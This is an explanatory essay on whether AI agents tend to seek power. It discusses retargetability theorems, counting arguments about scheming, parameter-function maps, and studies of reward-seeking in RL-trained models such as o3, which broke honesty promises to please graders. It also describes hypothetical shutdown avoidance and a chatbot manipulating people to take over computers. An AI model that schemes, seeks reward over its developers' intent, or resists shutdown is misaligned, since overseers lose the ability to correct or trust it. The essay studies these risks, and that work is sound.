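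Let A be a set of outcomes and B a larger set that the agent can reach only by seeking power. In Pac-Man, A contains death and B contains the two fruits. Let θ be the setting and f(B | θ) the probability that the agent chooses something in B. The *orbit* of θ is the set of all its permuted versions, such as the six orders of 10, 5 and 0.

In the simplest definition, a decision-maker is retargetable from A to B if there is one permutation that always reverses a preference for A. Whenever f(A | θ) is greater than f(B | θ), applying the permutation to θ makes f(B) greater than f(A). An agent that dies for every θ fails this test.

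The stronger definition requires n such permutations for each orbit. Each must turn every setting that favours A into an allowed setting that favours B. Two different permutations must also never produce the same setting, whether they are applied to the same setting that favours A or to different ones.

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem is that if a decision-maker meets these conditions, then in every orbit

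number of settings that favour B ≥ n × number of settings that favour A.

Each setting that favours A leads to n settings that favour B, and all of these are different, so at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. At least n/(n + 1) of the settings in an orbit therefore favour B at least as much as A. With 16 permutations, this fraction is 16/17, as in the pixel world.

The theorem fails without the condition about different results. Turner and Tadepalli construct an artificial decision-maker with three outcomes and six settings, three of which favour death and three survival. Two permutations turn every setting that favours death into one that favours survival. One swaps the first number in the setting with the second, and the other swaps the first with the third. But their results overlap, so survival gets only as many settings as death, not twice as many.

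Having more options in B isn't enough either. Turner and Tadepalli require, for the kinds of agent they consider, that B contain n *copies* of A, meaning that we can turn A into n different parts of B by relabelling outcomes. Suppose A is one guaranteed outcome and B consists of two gambles between two other outcomes, one with 70 to 30 odds and the other with those odds reversed. B has more options, but relabelling can't turn a guaranteed outcome into a gamble. If the utilities are 10, 8 and 0, the best gamble between 10 and 0 has an expected utility of 7. The guaranteed outcome is therefore best whenever its utility is 10 or 8, which happens in four of the six ways to assign these utilities to the outcomes.

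When B does contain the copies, the theorem covers many kinds of agents, including agents that choose the worst option, agents that draw a few options at random and take the best, and agents that are only more likely to choose options with higher utility. Turner and Tadepalli prove that it holds for any rule that chooses using only the options' expected utilities, because such a rule does not depend on how the options are labeled.

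The theorem still counts settings, which for most of these agents are goals. It weights every permutation equally, so it relies on the same assumption as the original theorem about reward functions.

### What the random chooser chooses

Turner and Tadepalli use "random" for several different choosers, though the paper's abstract describes decision-making that ranges "from optimal, to random", which could suggest that even an agent acting at random tends to seek power. In Pac-Man, the random chooser gives equal probability to each final state, so it survives two thirds of the time. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari adventure game, one random chooser picks evenly among the five possible first moves. Another picks evenly among all the screens the player could see after 1,000 steps, then follows some policy that leads to that screen.

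None of these acts at random at every step. A footnote compares the difference to that between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a randomly chosen destination. In the fifty-step world, an agent that picks its final observation at random stays on 90 per cent of the time, while one that picks each action at random stays on 0.5 per cent of the time. The first agent trivially satisfies the definition of retargetability, because it always favours survival and so never has a preference for shutdown that would need reversing. The second favours shutdown over lasting to the end whatever its setting, so it isn't retargetable towards survival, for the same reason as the stubborn agent.

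Retargetability over actions also differs from retargetability over outcomes. *Montezuma's Revenge* begins with the player on a platform above a ladder, with five possible moves, one of which is to climb down. If the other four were fatal, an agent whose setting assigns a value to each first move would choose a fatal move under most settings, because there are more of them. An agent whose setting assigns a value to each final screen would usually climb down, because it could reach most screens only by staying alive. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying, but also less useful to people who want an AI to accomplish something.

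### Leaving the first room

The rest of the *Montezuma's Revenge* discussion is about whether an agent leaves the first room. It is a mathematical argument, semi-formal in places, and not an experiment. The game is set in a temple where the player collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. Rewards are so rare that learning algorithms did poorly at it for years.

First, suppose the agent plans perfectly to reach the highest-value screen it can at step 1,000, and each screen can have any value. Far more screens require leaving the room than don't, because there are more places to be and more combinations of items and points outside it. If at least n times as many screens require leaving as don't, then in every orbit at least n times as many reward functions favour leaving as favour staying. Turner and Tadepalli don't calculate n, but it must be very large.

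People rarely write reward functions that assign an unrelated number to every possible screen. A more realistic one gives a fixed number of points for each kind of item the player holds at the end, so it has only four numbers to permute. A player who stays in the first room can finish with a key or nothing, while a player who leaves can finish with only a sword, only a torch, only an amulet or nothing. We can swap the key's value with that of any of the other three items, so for a perfect planner the guaranteed ratio is three to one. This simpler way of expressing goals reduces an enormous guaranteed majority to three quarters, even though the room and the agent's abilities haven't changed.

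For agents that have to learn, the result also depends on how well they explore. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never gets out of the first room under any of these item-based rewards. Changing the reward can't make it leave, so it isn't retargetable in this sense. An algorithm that can explore a few more rooms might stay for the key under one reward function and fetch a sword if we swap the two items' values. Go-Explore, a later algorithm designed for games like this one, can probably discover much more of the level, and Turner and Tadepalli expect it to be even more retargetable.

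They speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable, because a good training method should succeed at many tasks. DQN stays in the room even when the task requires leaving, while an algorithm that succeeds at such a task has to leave. But a competent agent has no need to leave when the task is in the room. If the only reward is for being at the starting point, any reasonable algorithm will learn to stay there.

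## Counting what training produces

Companies usually build an AI system by starting with a neural network whose *parameters*, the numbers that determine what it does, are random, and adjusting them until the network performs well. This process is more likely to produce some successful policies than others. If we knew how likely each policy was, we could add up the probabilities of the ones that seek power. We don't, so people who make claims about "most" goals or policies tend to use the principle of indifference and give every possibility the same weight.

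### Bertrand's paradox

In the 1880s, the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a puzzle that poses a problem for this habit. He imagined an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners touching the circle, and a chord (a straight line between two points on the circle) drawn at random. He asked how likely the chord is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

We could choose the chord by picking two random points on the circle and joining them. If we turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first point, the chord is longer than a side when the second point falls on the arc between the other two corners. That arc is a third of the circle, so the probability is 1/3. Or we could pick a random radius and a random point on it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. Each side of the triangle is half a radius from the centre, so the chord is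 longer than a side if the point is on the inner half of the radius, and the probability is 1/2. We could also pick a random point inside the circle and draw the chord that has this point as its midpoint. The chord is then longer than a side if the point falls inside a smaller circle with the same centre and half the radius. That circle has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

A 2026 forum post applied the paradox to AI. Its author argued that "random" has no meaning until we know something about how the choice is made, and that people who count the goals a superintelligent AI might have leave this out. The author compared such counts to a Mercator map, on which Greenland looks almost as large as Africa. The fifty-step world has the same problem, since 0.5 per cent of policies but 89 per cent of observation histories avoid the off switch.

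One commenter replied that some real process produces each AI, even if we are unsure what it is, and that friendly goals would make up a tiny share of almost any space we might count over. For example, the commenter thought that some of the possible parameter settings of an enormous network would produce a superintelligence, but that only a vanishingly small fraction of those would be friendly.

The author answered with an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, and most would produce blobs of brain. Many intelligent animals have legs anyway, because evolution doesn't pick DNA sequences at random and legs were useful in the places where it happened. The author thought we don't know how hard it is to build a training process that favours "don't kill people" the way evolution favoured legs.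 The author still thought that counts provide some evidence, but less the further they are from how people actually train AI systems.

### The overfitting objection

Because researchers have trained so many neural networks, we can check whether weighting the possibilities equally would have predicted how they turned out. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) does this in response to Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report on *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well during training as part of a plan to gain power later. Carlsmith's report sets out the argument that an AI that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to score well in training, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because its good behavior is strategic. There are therefore "more" high-scoring schemers than non-schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce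 a schemer.

Belrose and Pope argue that, by the same reasoning, neural networks should always overfit, doing well on the training examples and badly on new ones. Consider a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers, so there are about 10⁴³⁰'¹⁰⁰'⁸²⁸ functions from problems to answers. If the training set contains 992 problems, about 10⁴³⁰'⁰⁹⁶'⁵⁶¹ of these functions get all of them right, but only around one in 10¹⁸⁵'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ of those also gets more than half of the remaining problems right. Yet real networks trained on these 992 problems do learn to solve new ones. The count also implies that larger networks should do worse on new problems, because they can represent more functions, most of them bad, but in practice wider networks usually do better.

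Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by training networks with an extra reward for failing on examples outside the training set. These networks were nearly perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on the others. Their parameters were quite close to those of networks that had learned the task properly. Ordinary training didn't end up at one of these bad settings, though it easily could have.

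This is strong evidence against giving all functions equal weight. A policy is a function from situations to actions, so the objection applies directly to the count in which only 0.5 per cent of policies survive all fifty steps. It gives no reason to think the true share is higher or lower. It also doesn't show how well training generalises to the situations that matter most for power-seeking. New addition problems are much like the old ones, whereas an AI that could resist shutdown for the first time might be in a situation unlike anything in its training. Belrose and Pope cite research in which performance in training predicted performance on test sets that looked fairly different, but none of those tests gave a system a chance to escape human control.

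Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he found a looser version of the argument most compelling: there seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up as a schemer and still get high reward, so without some further reason to think training wouldn't select one, the possibility deserves substantive weight. Belrose and Pope reply that the same could be said of overfitting. But Carlsmith's version allows for such a further reason, and decades of networks that generalised now give us one for overfitting. Someone who gave overfitting substantive weight before seeing those networks wasn't unreasonable. The looser argument is therefore harder to refute, but it is also imprecise, since "substantive" could mean 5 per cent or 50.

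### Whether goals come before behaviour

Belrose and Pope's second objection concerns whether to count goals at all. The philosopher Michael Huemer has suggested applying the principle of indifference only to whatever is most basic in an explanation. If X causes Y, we may treat the possible values of X as equally likely, but not those of Y. If an AI consists of a general engine for achieving goals and a separate slot that contains the goal, the goal explains the behaviour, and on Huemer's view we should count goals. But if an AI learns many habits for different situations, and people later describe those habits by saying that it has a goal, the behaviour is more basic than the goal. Belrose and Pope think the second picture is closer to the truth, partly because a separate engine would use resources to keep information that is useless for its current goal in case it ever got another one.

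Even a system with an explicit objective may not behave as though it had that goal. In an example from Belrose and Pope, a hospital asks a language model for a number of possible operation plans, and a second program picks the one that looks least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If the language model suggests only a few sensible plans, the program picks a sensible one, but if it suggests an astronomical number, the program might pick a plan in which staff clean the operating room forever and never operate, because such a plan gets an extreme score. Belrose and Pope see no reason to expect the chosen plan to involve blackmailing the hospital into cancelling all surgery. The objective adjusts the weights that plans already had, so predicting the result requires knowing both those weights and the objective.

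None of this makes it any better to weight all behaviours equally. A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, so behaviour isn't the most basic thing in the explanation either.

### Algorithms, parameters and functions

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who had made counting arguments about scheming for years, agreed that counting functions was a mistake but said his own arguments had never done so. He usually had in mind a count over infinite strings of bits, read as programs, which is close to weighting programs by simplicity. When a participant asked whether instrumental convergence was also an unsound counting argument, Hubinger answered that a valid version exists but has to count algorithms instead of functions.

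Nora Belrose objected that nobody can run the idealised prediction method behind the count over bit strings, and that it works very differently from neural network training. Belrose also doubted that there is always a fact about which algorithm a network is carrying out. Hubinger granted that the idealised method is wrong in many ways and suggested replacing it with whatever is closest to deep learning and still simple enough to reason about. Belrose pointed out that such a replacement already exists, since mathematicians can describe the distribution over functions that comes from giving a very wide network random parameters. Hubinger liked this kind of count but said that it is hard to draw conclusions about deception from it. Belrose thought this meant the argument had not been made, because the claim that more parameter settings lead to scheming than to honesty is a substantive empirical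 one that "could easily turn out to be false".

The difference between counting functions and counting parameter settings is easy to see in the fifty-step world. Suppose an agent stores a full table of instructions, one for every situation, and has one extra parameter, a mode. In the first mode it follows the table. In the second it ignores everything except the first entry and repeats that action at every step. The second mode adds no new policies, because some tables already repeat one action. But if all parameter settings are equally likely, half of them now produce one of just ten policies. Nine tenths of that half survive all fifty steps, compared with 0.5 per cent of the other half, so the share that survives is

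½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.00515 ≈ 45 per cent.

The gap widens if we keep only the agents that show a 7 at step 5. Of the successful policies, counted equally, 0.9 per cent stay on to the end, compared with 61 per cent of the successful parameter settings. Nearly all of that 61 per cent take action 7 at every step.

The rule that turns parameters into behaviour is called the *parameter-function map*. It gives every function a weight:

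weight of function f = probability that random parameters make the network compute f

Real networks also have many parameter settings that produce the same function. For example, swapping two of a network's internal units, along with all their connections, changes the parameters but not the outputs. Some functions take up far more of the parameter space than others, which could explain why networks learn to add.

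### Trained networks and random ones

A function could have a large weight and still be a rare result of training. The usual training method, *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), doesn't draw parameters at random. It makes many small adjustments, each of which reduces the error on a few examples. Mingard and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested how much difference this makes. For several standard kinds of network and dataset, they compared two probabilities. One was the probability that SGD, run until the network makes no errors on the training set, ends at a particular function. They estimated it by training between 10,000 and a million networks and recording how often each function came up, treating two networks as the same function if they gave the same answers on a set of test examples. The other was the probability of getting that function by drawing parameters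 at random and keeping only the draws that make no errors on the training set:

weight of f ÷ total weight of all functions that fit the training set

Mingard and colleagues estimated the probability under random sampling mathematically, because nearly every random draw of settings fails to fit the data. It correlated well with the probability under SGD. In both cases, a tiny fraction of the possible functions had most of the probability, and these tended to be simple functions that did well on new examples. Mingard and colleagues concluded that SGD behaves roughly like random sampling from the settings that fit the data, and that networks generalise mainly because of the parameter-function map, not SGD. In the fifty-step world, this would mean that an agent with the extra mode learns to repeat action 7 about as often as random settings that pass the test do.

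Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate how likely random parameters are to land in the region around a single trained network where its behaviour stays nearly the same. They start at the network's parameters, move away in random directions and record how far they can go before its outputs change by more than a set amount. They use these distances to estimate the region's volume, which is the probability they want. The negative logarithm of this probability serves as a measure of how much information the network contains. The region gets smaller as a language model trains, and networks that overfit have smaller regions than networks that generalise. Other regions may contain networks that behave the same way, so the estimate may be lower than the total probability of that behaviour.

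Both studies support counting parameter settings instead of functions, but neither measured power-seeking. Two networks can give the same answers on every test example and still differ in how they would respond to someone trying to switch them off. To settle Belrose's question, researchers would have to compare the total volume of settings that do well in training and produce a network that seeks power with the volume of those that do well and produce one that doesn't. Turner, who sided with Belrose and Pope, thought that any repaired counting argument would need such an estimate, and that producing one would probably be a fundamental advance in the theory of deep learning.

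Agents that learn by *reinforcement learning*, in which training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, raise a further difficulty. What they do affects what they see next, so they don't train on a fixed set of examples. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the theory of parameter volumes to this case. It uses a policy's *regret*, which is how far its score falls short of the best possible score, and a number λ that is larger for more complex policies, whose regions of parameter space are smaller. In the usual approximation for theories of this kind, the weight of a region after n units of experience is proportional to

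e^(−n × regret) × n^(−λ).

With little experience, a low λ can matter more than a low regret. Suppose a simple policy has a regret of 0.2 and a λ of 5, and a complex one has no regret and a λ of 25. The simple policy has more weight until n reaches about 650, and after that the complex one does. The paper predicts that training moves from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret. In a small grid world, regret fell in sudden steps while complexity rose. If the same is true of larger systems, the share of policies that seek power could change during training, even if the task stays the same.

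### Optimal agents and trained agents

Richard Ngo had raised a related problem with Turner's theorems before either of them knew of these results. Turner had claimed that most reward functions lead to agents with strong instrumental goals. Ngo replied that this depends on how the agent develops. A highly intelligent planner with no goals yet would probably seek power if it were trained on a random reward function. But a network with random parameters, trained the same way, would probably get stuck early and never form anything like a goal.

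In an extreme example from the fifty-step world, the agent earns a point only if it produces one exact observation history, chosen at random beforehand. The agent stays on in 8/9 of the possible histories, so an optimal agent survives for 89 per cent of these reward functions. A learner that starts by choosing actions at random would need about 10⁵⁰ attempts to earn its first point for a typical history, so in practice it never earns one. Training therefore never changes it, and it goes on surviving 0.5 per cent of the time.

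Turner defended the study of optimal policies as a first step. He argued that researchers use some training methods that provably reach the optimal policy in the long run, and that anyone who thinks a system is safe only because it is suboptimal should have a good explanation of why it will stay suboptimal. Ngo answered that the proofs don't apply to the methods that work in practice, and that the optimal policy in anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and need infinite computing power. He argued that nobody would try to predict what people do by studying the best possible arrangement of human neurons, which might include enormous knowledge at birth.

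Turner compared the theorems to physicists' simplified models, such as treating a cow as a perfect sphere. Ngo thought the theorems' idealizations were so extreme that they produced a different effect from the one they were meant to explain. Turner's better argument was that an agent doesn't have to be perfect to avoid an obvious mistake. We can predict that Garry Kasparov won't let a beginner checkmate him in two moves, even though we can't predict how he will open the game. If people can see that shutdown is a bad way to pursue most goals, a capable AI should see it too.

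That may be true of an AI with a goal and the ability to plan, but it leaves open which goals training produces. Ngo suggested that networks might be very good at learning to follow rules and very bad at learning to pursue consequences. Agents trained on almost any reward function could then do well without seeking power. Turner later added a note to the exchange, saying that Ngo had been right and that disagreeing had been a serious error that made Turner's work much less useful. Turner still thought the theorems were interesting if they were about goals an AI uses in its own planning rather than about reward functions.

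### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramár (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to account for training in the count. They assume that a trained agent has learned one of the goals in its *training-compatible goal set*, which contains every reward function that agrees with the rewards the agent received in training. These functions can assign different rewards to situations that didn't come up in training. The agent then faces a new situation in which it can shut down or avoid shutdown.

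The proof again works by swapping rewards. It starts with a goal for which shutting down is best, then swaps the reward for the shutdown state with the reward for some other state that the agent could reach and keep returning to. If training never involved either state, the new goal fits the training data as well as the old one. The agent collects the shutdown reward once but can collect the other reward repeatedly. Suppose shutdown is worth 20, the other state is worth 1 per step, and a reward loses a tenth of its value with each step of delay. Staying in the other state forever is then worth 10 in total, so the agent prefers to shut down. After the swap, staying is worth 200 and shutdown is worth 1. Krakovna and Kramár conclude, under simplified assumptions, that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in the new situation.

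The size of the majority depends on what training left out. Suppose engineers in the fifty-step world block actions 0, 8 and 9 during training, and the agent learns a goal about the final observation. Training fixes how the agent values the numerals from 1 to 7 but not how it values 8, 9 and "off". Any goal that is compatible with training and ranks "off" highest has two counterparts, one in which "off" has swapped values with 8 and one in which it has swapped with 9, so at least two thirds of the rearranged goals favour staying on. If the engineers had blocked only action 0, training would have left no numeral's value open to swap with that of "off", and the argument would give no majority. The argument would also fail if training included shutdown and fixed its value.

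This count is closer to real training than a count of all reward functions, because it uses equal weights only in cases the training data don't cover. But the parameter-function map matters most in those cases. The functions that get all 992 addition problems right also agree on the training data, yet weighting them equally gave the wrong prediction about new problems. A forum commenter who preferred this approach to Turner's noted that any realistic version would have to weight the compatible goals by how likely training is to produce each one.

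Thorstad makes a similar point about all the theorems that work by swapping values. An agent acts on the values it has, so it matters little what it would do with rearranged values unless it could easily have ended up with them. Thorstad considers a choice between helping an old lady across the street, valued at 1, and robbing her, valued at −100. Swapping the numbers gives the values of a robber, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad was lucky not to become one. Adding blackmail and murder as options produces more rearrangements that favour crime without making a life of crime any more likely. Similarly, an AI with some capacity for moral learning might reliably come to prefer shutdown to harming people, however many harmful options it has. Thorstad concludes that predicting an agent's behaviour from the theorems requires assumptions about how it learns and what it trains on. Even an argument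 that agents seek some power would not establish that they seek enough to disempower humanity.

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the theorems but also finds limits to what they predict, even for agents whose goals are random. Suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes and has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving the other nine at 1/12 each. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the others equally should take the first option, which guarantees that it avoids the bad outcome. An agent that likes only one outcome should take the second, which gives it a 1/4 chance of success instead of 1/9. Treating all outcomes alike doesn't tell us which kind of agent is more common, so we can't call either option more powerful in a sense that would predict the choice.

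This problem disappears when an agent has a good chance of gaining almost absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. An agent with nearly any goal would then do better by taking that power, unless it already expects to do very well without it or the attempt would set back its goal too much. In a world of many competing agents, where nobody can get close to absolute power, Tarsney expects the theorems to be relatively uninformative. He does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

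### What reinforcement learning selects

Thorstad's optimism about moral learning rests partly on an exchange with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which refused to consider infecting all humans with tumours to cure cancer faster. An answer like this is evidence that a model knows what people approve of, but it doesn't show whether the model acts on that knowledge. Researchers have begun to test how reinforcement learning affects whether models act on what they know.

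*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies *reward-seeking*, the degree to which a model acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that acts on what its grader rewards and a model that acts on what its developers intend behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one experiment, one copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy's documents implied the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies the same task, in which they could keep a promise to be honest or break it to finish the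 work.

The study used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a long run of reinforcement learning that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. An early version broke its promise 40 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a later version, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests, the models also increasingly favoured the grader's preferences over those of users or developers as training went on. Their choices changed little when the documents set two other authorities against each other.

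Reward-seeking differs from *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a well-known game-playing program that steered its boat in circles to collect points. The program was reward hacking even though it had no concept of a reward. A model that decides not to cheat on a programming test because a grader would probably notice is reward-seeking but not reward hacking.

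Trying to please a grader isn't power-seeking either. If an agent in the fifty-step world wants only to please its grader, it stays on when it believes the grader rewards a 7 at the end, and switches itself off when it believes the grader rewards "off". Højmark and colleagues note, however, that a model might please its grader to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding changes to its goals or gaining influence later. A model that cares about reward for its own sake might also try to take control of the process that assigns it. Their experiments don't distinguish between these motives.

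The finding may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. The result may depend on the amount or kind of training, but one failed replication on a different model can't show which.

Reward-seeking might spread because it works on almost every task. If a model practises 1,000 times on one task, a trick that works only on that task has 1,000 chances to earn reward. If the same 1,000 attempts are spread across 100 tasks, each such trick has only ten chances, but working out what the grader will score highly can earn reward in every attempt. *Physics of RL* explores this idea in a toy mathematical model, where enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant by the end, however unlikely it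 was at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal way to measure the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. The researchers checked the framework in experiments on several models and training setups.

Mingard and colleagues found that, among functions that fit the data, training produces each one roughly in proportion to how often random parameters produce it. But if a strategy can start out extremely rare and still take over during reinforcement learning, the share of random parameter settings that produce it is a poor guide to how common it will be afterwards. Staying on might spread this way too. If an agent in the fifty-step world trains on nine tasks, each requiring it to finish on a different numeral, then taking action 7 at the last step earns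 reward in only one of them, while avoiding action 0 helps in all nine. The effect would be weaker if some of the tasks rewarded shutting down on request.

Reinforcement learning can also favour traits that developers want. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for beneficial behaviour in realistic scenarios. The models improved on dozens of tests of aligned behaviour, including some in areas the training hadn't covered, and the gains persisted when people tried to undermine them. These results are encouraging, but a model that is good at guessing what graders want could also do well on many such tests.

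Højmark and colleagues suggest using their method to study other dispositions, and power-seeking would be an obvious candidate. Researchers could teach two copies of a model opposite beliefs about whether shutdown would keep it from finishing its work, then try to shut both down. If the only copy to resist is the one that believes it would, that copy is probably resisting so that it can finish. Repeating the test on versions from different stages of training would show whether the tendency grows during training.

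## What counting policies implies for state-based and history-based goals

Tests like these could eventually show which policies training produces. For now, most arguments about power-seeking start from the assumption that goals are about states, or about histories. That assumption also weights policies, because it determines which of them count as the same.

### Merging courses of action

A goal can't distinguish between two courses of action that lead to the same outcome. If only the final observation matters, every series of actions that ends on a 7 gets the same score. Choosing what goals can be about therefore merges courses of action into groups, one for each outcome. If each outcome's utility is an independent draw from the same range, every outcome is equally likely to be the best, however many courses of action lead to it. So

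share of goals that favour survival = outcomes open to survivors ÷ all outcomes.

In the fifty-step world, 0.5 per cent of policies stay on to the end if we weight all policies equally. We can merge policies in stages, starting with those that produce the same series of fifty actions. Each series fixes what a policy does in fifty situations and leaves the rest open, so every group contains the same number of policies, and the share of groups that stay on is also 0.5 per cent. This is why goals over action-observation histories give the same result as counting policies equally.

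Next, we merge series that give the agent the same observations. Series in which the agent stays on all look different, so none of them merge. But the 10⁴⁹ series that begin with action 0, a tenth of the total, all merge into the single history that shows "off" from the first step. Those that shut down later also merge, in smaller groups. This stage raises the surviving share from 0.5 to 89 per cent. Merging histories that end on the same observation then raises it only to 90 per cent, because almost as many histories end on each numeral as on "off".

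The majority for survival therefore comes from merging different numbers of series of actions into each final observation. About 1,700 times as many series end on "off" as on any one numeral, yet each of the ten final observations is best for a tenth of the goals. If we divide each observation's tenth equally among the series that lead to it, a series ending on 7 gets about 1,700 times the weight of one ending on "off".

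Uneven merging can also reduce the share of goals that favour survival. Suppose the screen freezes at shutdown and permanently shows the step at which the agent switched itself off. There are then fifty final states in which the agent is off and still nine in which it is on, so 9/59 of goals over final states, or 15 per cent, favour staying on. These goals are still state-based. The earlier majority depended on the state not recording when the agent shut down.

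Merging also changes how much a mistake in a goal matters. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah considers utility functions that give some histories a 1 and the rest a 0. If designers accidentally give a 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs a toe, the function is slightly wrong, but no catastrophe follows. But in the fifty-step world, a goal over final observations that overvalues a 7 overvalues all 5.7 × 10⁴⁶ observation histories that end on one. Shah concludes that the usual fear of slightly wrong utility functions is really about functions that are wrong about some high-level concept.

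### A log of past actions

Now suppose an engineer adds a fifty-digit memory chip that records every command the agent issues, including the idle ones after shutdown. The off switch and the screen work as before. But if the final state includes the chip's contents, there are 10⁵⁰ possible final states, and the agent is on in 9⁵⁰ of them. The share of goals over final states that favour survival falls from 9/10 to about 0.5 per cent.

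Even a chip that keeps only the last command removes the majority, because a surviving agent can then reach nine final states and a switched-off agent can reach ten. If the chip can store all fifty commands but stops recording at shutdown, the majority returns.

| What the final state records | Final states with the agent on | Final states with the agent off | Share of goals favouring survival |
|---|---|---|---|
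| Whether the power light is on | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| The screen | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| The screen, frozen with the time of shutdown | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| The screen and the last command | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| The screen and a log that stops at shutdown | 9⁵⁰ | (9⁵⁰ − 1)/8 | 89% |
| The screen and a log that continues after shutdown | 9⁵⁰ | 10⁵⁰ − 9⁵⁰ | 0.5% |

Ofer and Turner argued about logs of this kind before Turner wrote the pixel argument. Their example was a chatbot rewarded for the payments it gets from customers. In this simplified example, no computer inside the world runs the chatbot, and its messages just appear there. Ofer thought the best policy might well be to send a message that manipulates the customer into starting a process that takes over most of the world's computers, so that nobody can interfere with the payments.

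Turner replied that this claim concerns one reward function, whereas instrumental convergence concerns most of them. Nothing that happens in the world makes the chatbot more or less able to send messages. Mathematically, its task is equivalent to writing one string in each of a row of empty slots, and no string earns more reward than another under most reward functions.

In Ofer's version, however, a state was the position of every atom in an Earth-like world. If the physics is complicated enough, each message leaves traces that never fully disappear, and no two series of messages lead to the same state. The possible futures then form a tree in which every state has equally many branches and no branches rejoin. Turner's measure of power is roughly how well an agent can expect to do from a state when its reward function is random. Turner and Ofer both accepted that power, measured this way,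 is the same at every state in such a tree.

They disagreed about what this implies. Ofer pointed out that adding an action log that affects nothing else turns any environment into such a tree. If instrumental convergence can't exist in a tree, adding the log would eliminate it, which seemed absurd to Ofer.

Turner accepted that most goals over the states of the logged world favour no particular action, and explained why this isn't absurd. Most random goals over the original states favour avoiding shutdown. If we carry all these random goals over to the logged world, each favours the same actions as before, so the majority remains. But they are now a very unusual selection of goals, because none depends on what is in the log. The majority disappears only if we discard these goals and draw new ones that can assign any reward to any combination of world and log.

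Ofer asked why a log should be special, since a security camera in the robot's room also records what the robot does, and the recording is part of the state. Turner answered that a camera stops recording new actions once the robot has been destroyed, whereas the log "supernaturally" continues. The last two rows of the table show how much this difference matters. Ofer then considered confinement instead of death. A robot in a sealed box can keep moving its arms without affecting anything outside, and if the box is a small enough part of the world, this is nearly equivalent to being dead. But the inside of the box still records the movements.

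Turner's other reason for treating the log differently was that it makes odd goals easy to write down. We can reward any series of actions by giving a point if the log begins with it. Without a log, it is much harder to write a state-based reward that makes Pac-Man start by circling the level counterclockwise, although such rewards exist. Ofer thought most goals that depend on a long record of actions have no short description, so weighting goals by simplicity would leave these with little influence.

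Ofer's argument shows that the environment can't produce instrumental convergence by itself. The environment determines which states an agent can reach, but convergence also depends on which differences between those states matter to the agent's goals. Ofer went too far, though, in claiming that a log occupying a tiny part of the world shouldn't affect what most goals favour, even if all goals count equally. The chip that stores the log is tiny, but each extra digit multiplies the number of possible states by ten.

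We can put a number on what remains of the dispute. Let q be the weight of goals that ignore the log, and suppose the other goals treat every combination of screen and log as a separate outcome. The share that favours survival is then

0.9q + 0.005(1 − q),

which is more than half if q is above about 55 per cent. Turner, too, expected the goals that people want to give an AI to be highly structured, and so expected instrumental convergence to exist in practice. On that point the two were closer than the length of their exchange suggests.

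Ofer also noted that a log needn't be a separate device. If a world's laws determine both the past and the future from the present, a complete description of its final state is enough to work out everything that happened earlier, including the agent's actions, unless two actions have exactly the same effect. In such a world, goals over complete states can express nearly anything that goals over action-observation histories can. A commenter on Shah's post made a similar point, doubting that switching to world states would save the argument for instrumental convergence unless the states are very coarse and include only features that people care about. If so, we learn little from being told that a goal is about states unless we also know how much detail the states contain.

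### Goals about what would happen

Some goals depend on more than the whole history. Suppose two warehouse robots differ only in whether they would stop if their owners pressed the stop button, and nobody presses it. Every history-based goal gives both robots the same score, even though only one owner was in control of their robot.

This is why the participant who suggested splitting a goal into features and ratings wanted utility functions over policies themselves. "Humans have control over the AI" is a causal claim that depends on what the AI would do if people tried to correct it. The participant first tried to capture this with state-based goals, by rewarding states from which the right things would happen if someone intervened. But what would happen from a state depends on the policy, so the reward would no longer be a function of the state alone. A utility function over policies avoids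 this problem because a policy specifies what the AI would do even in situations that never arise.

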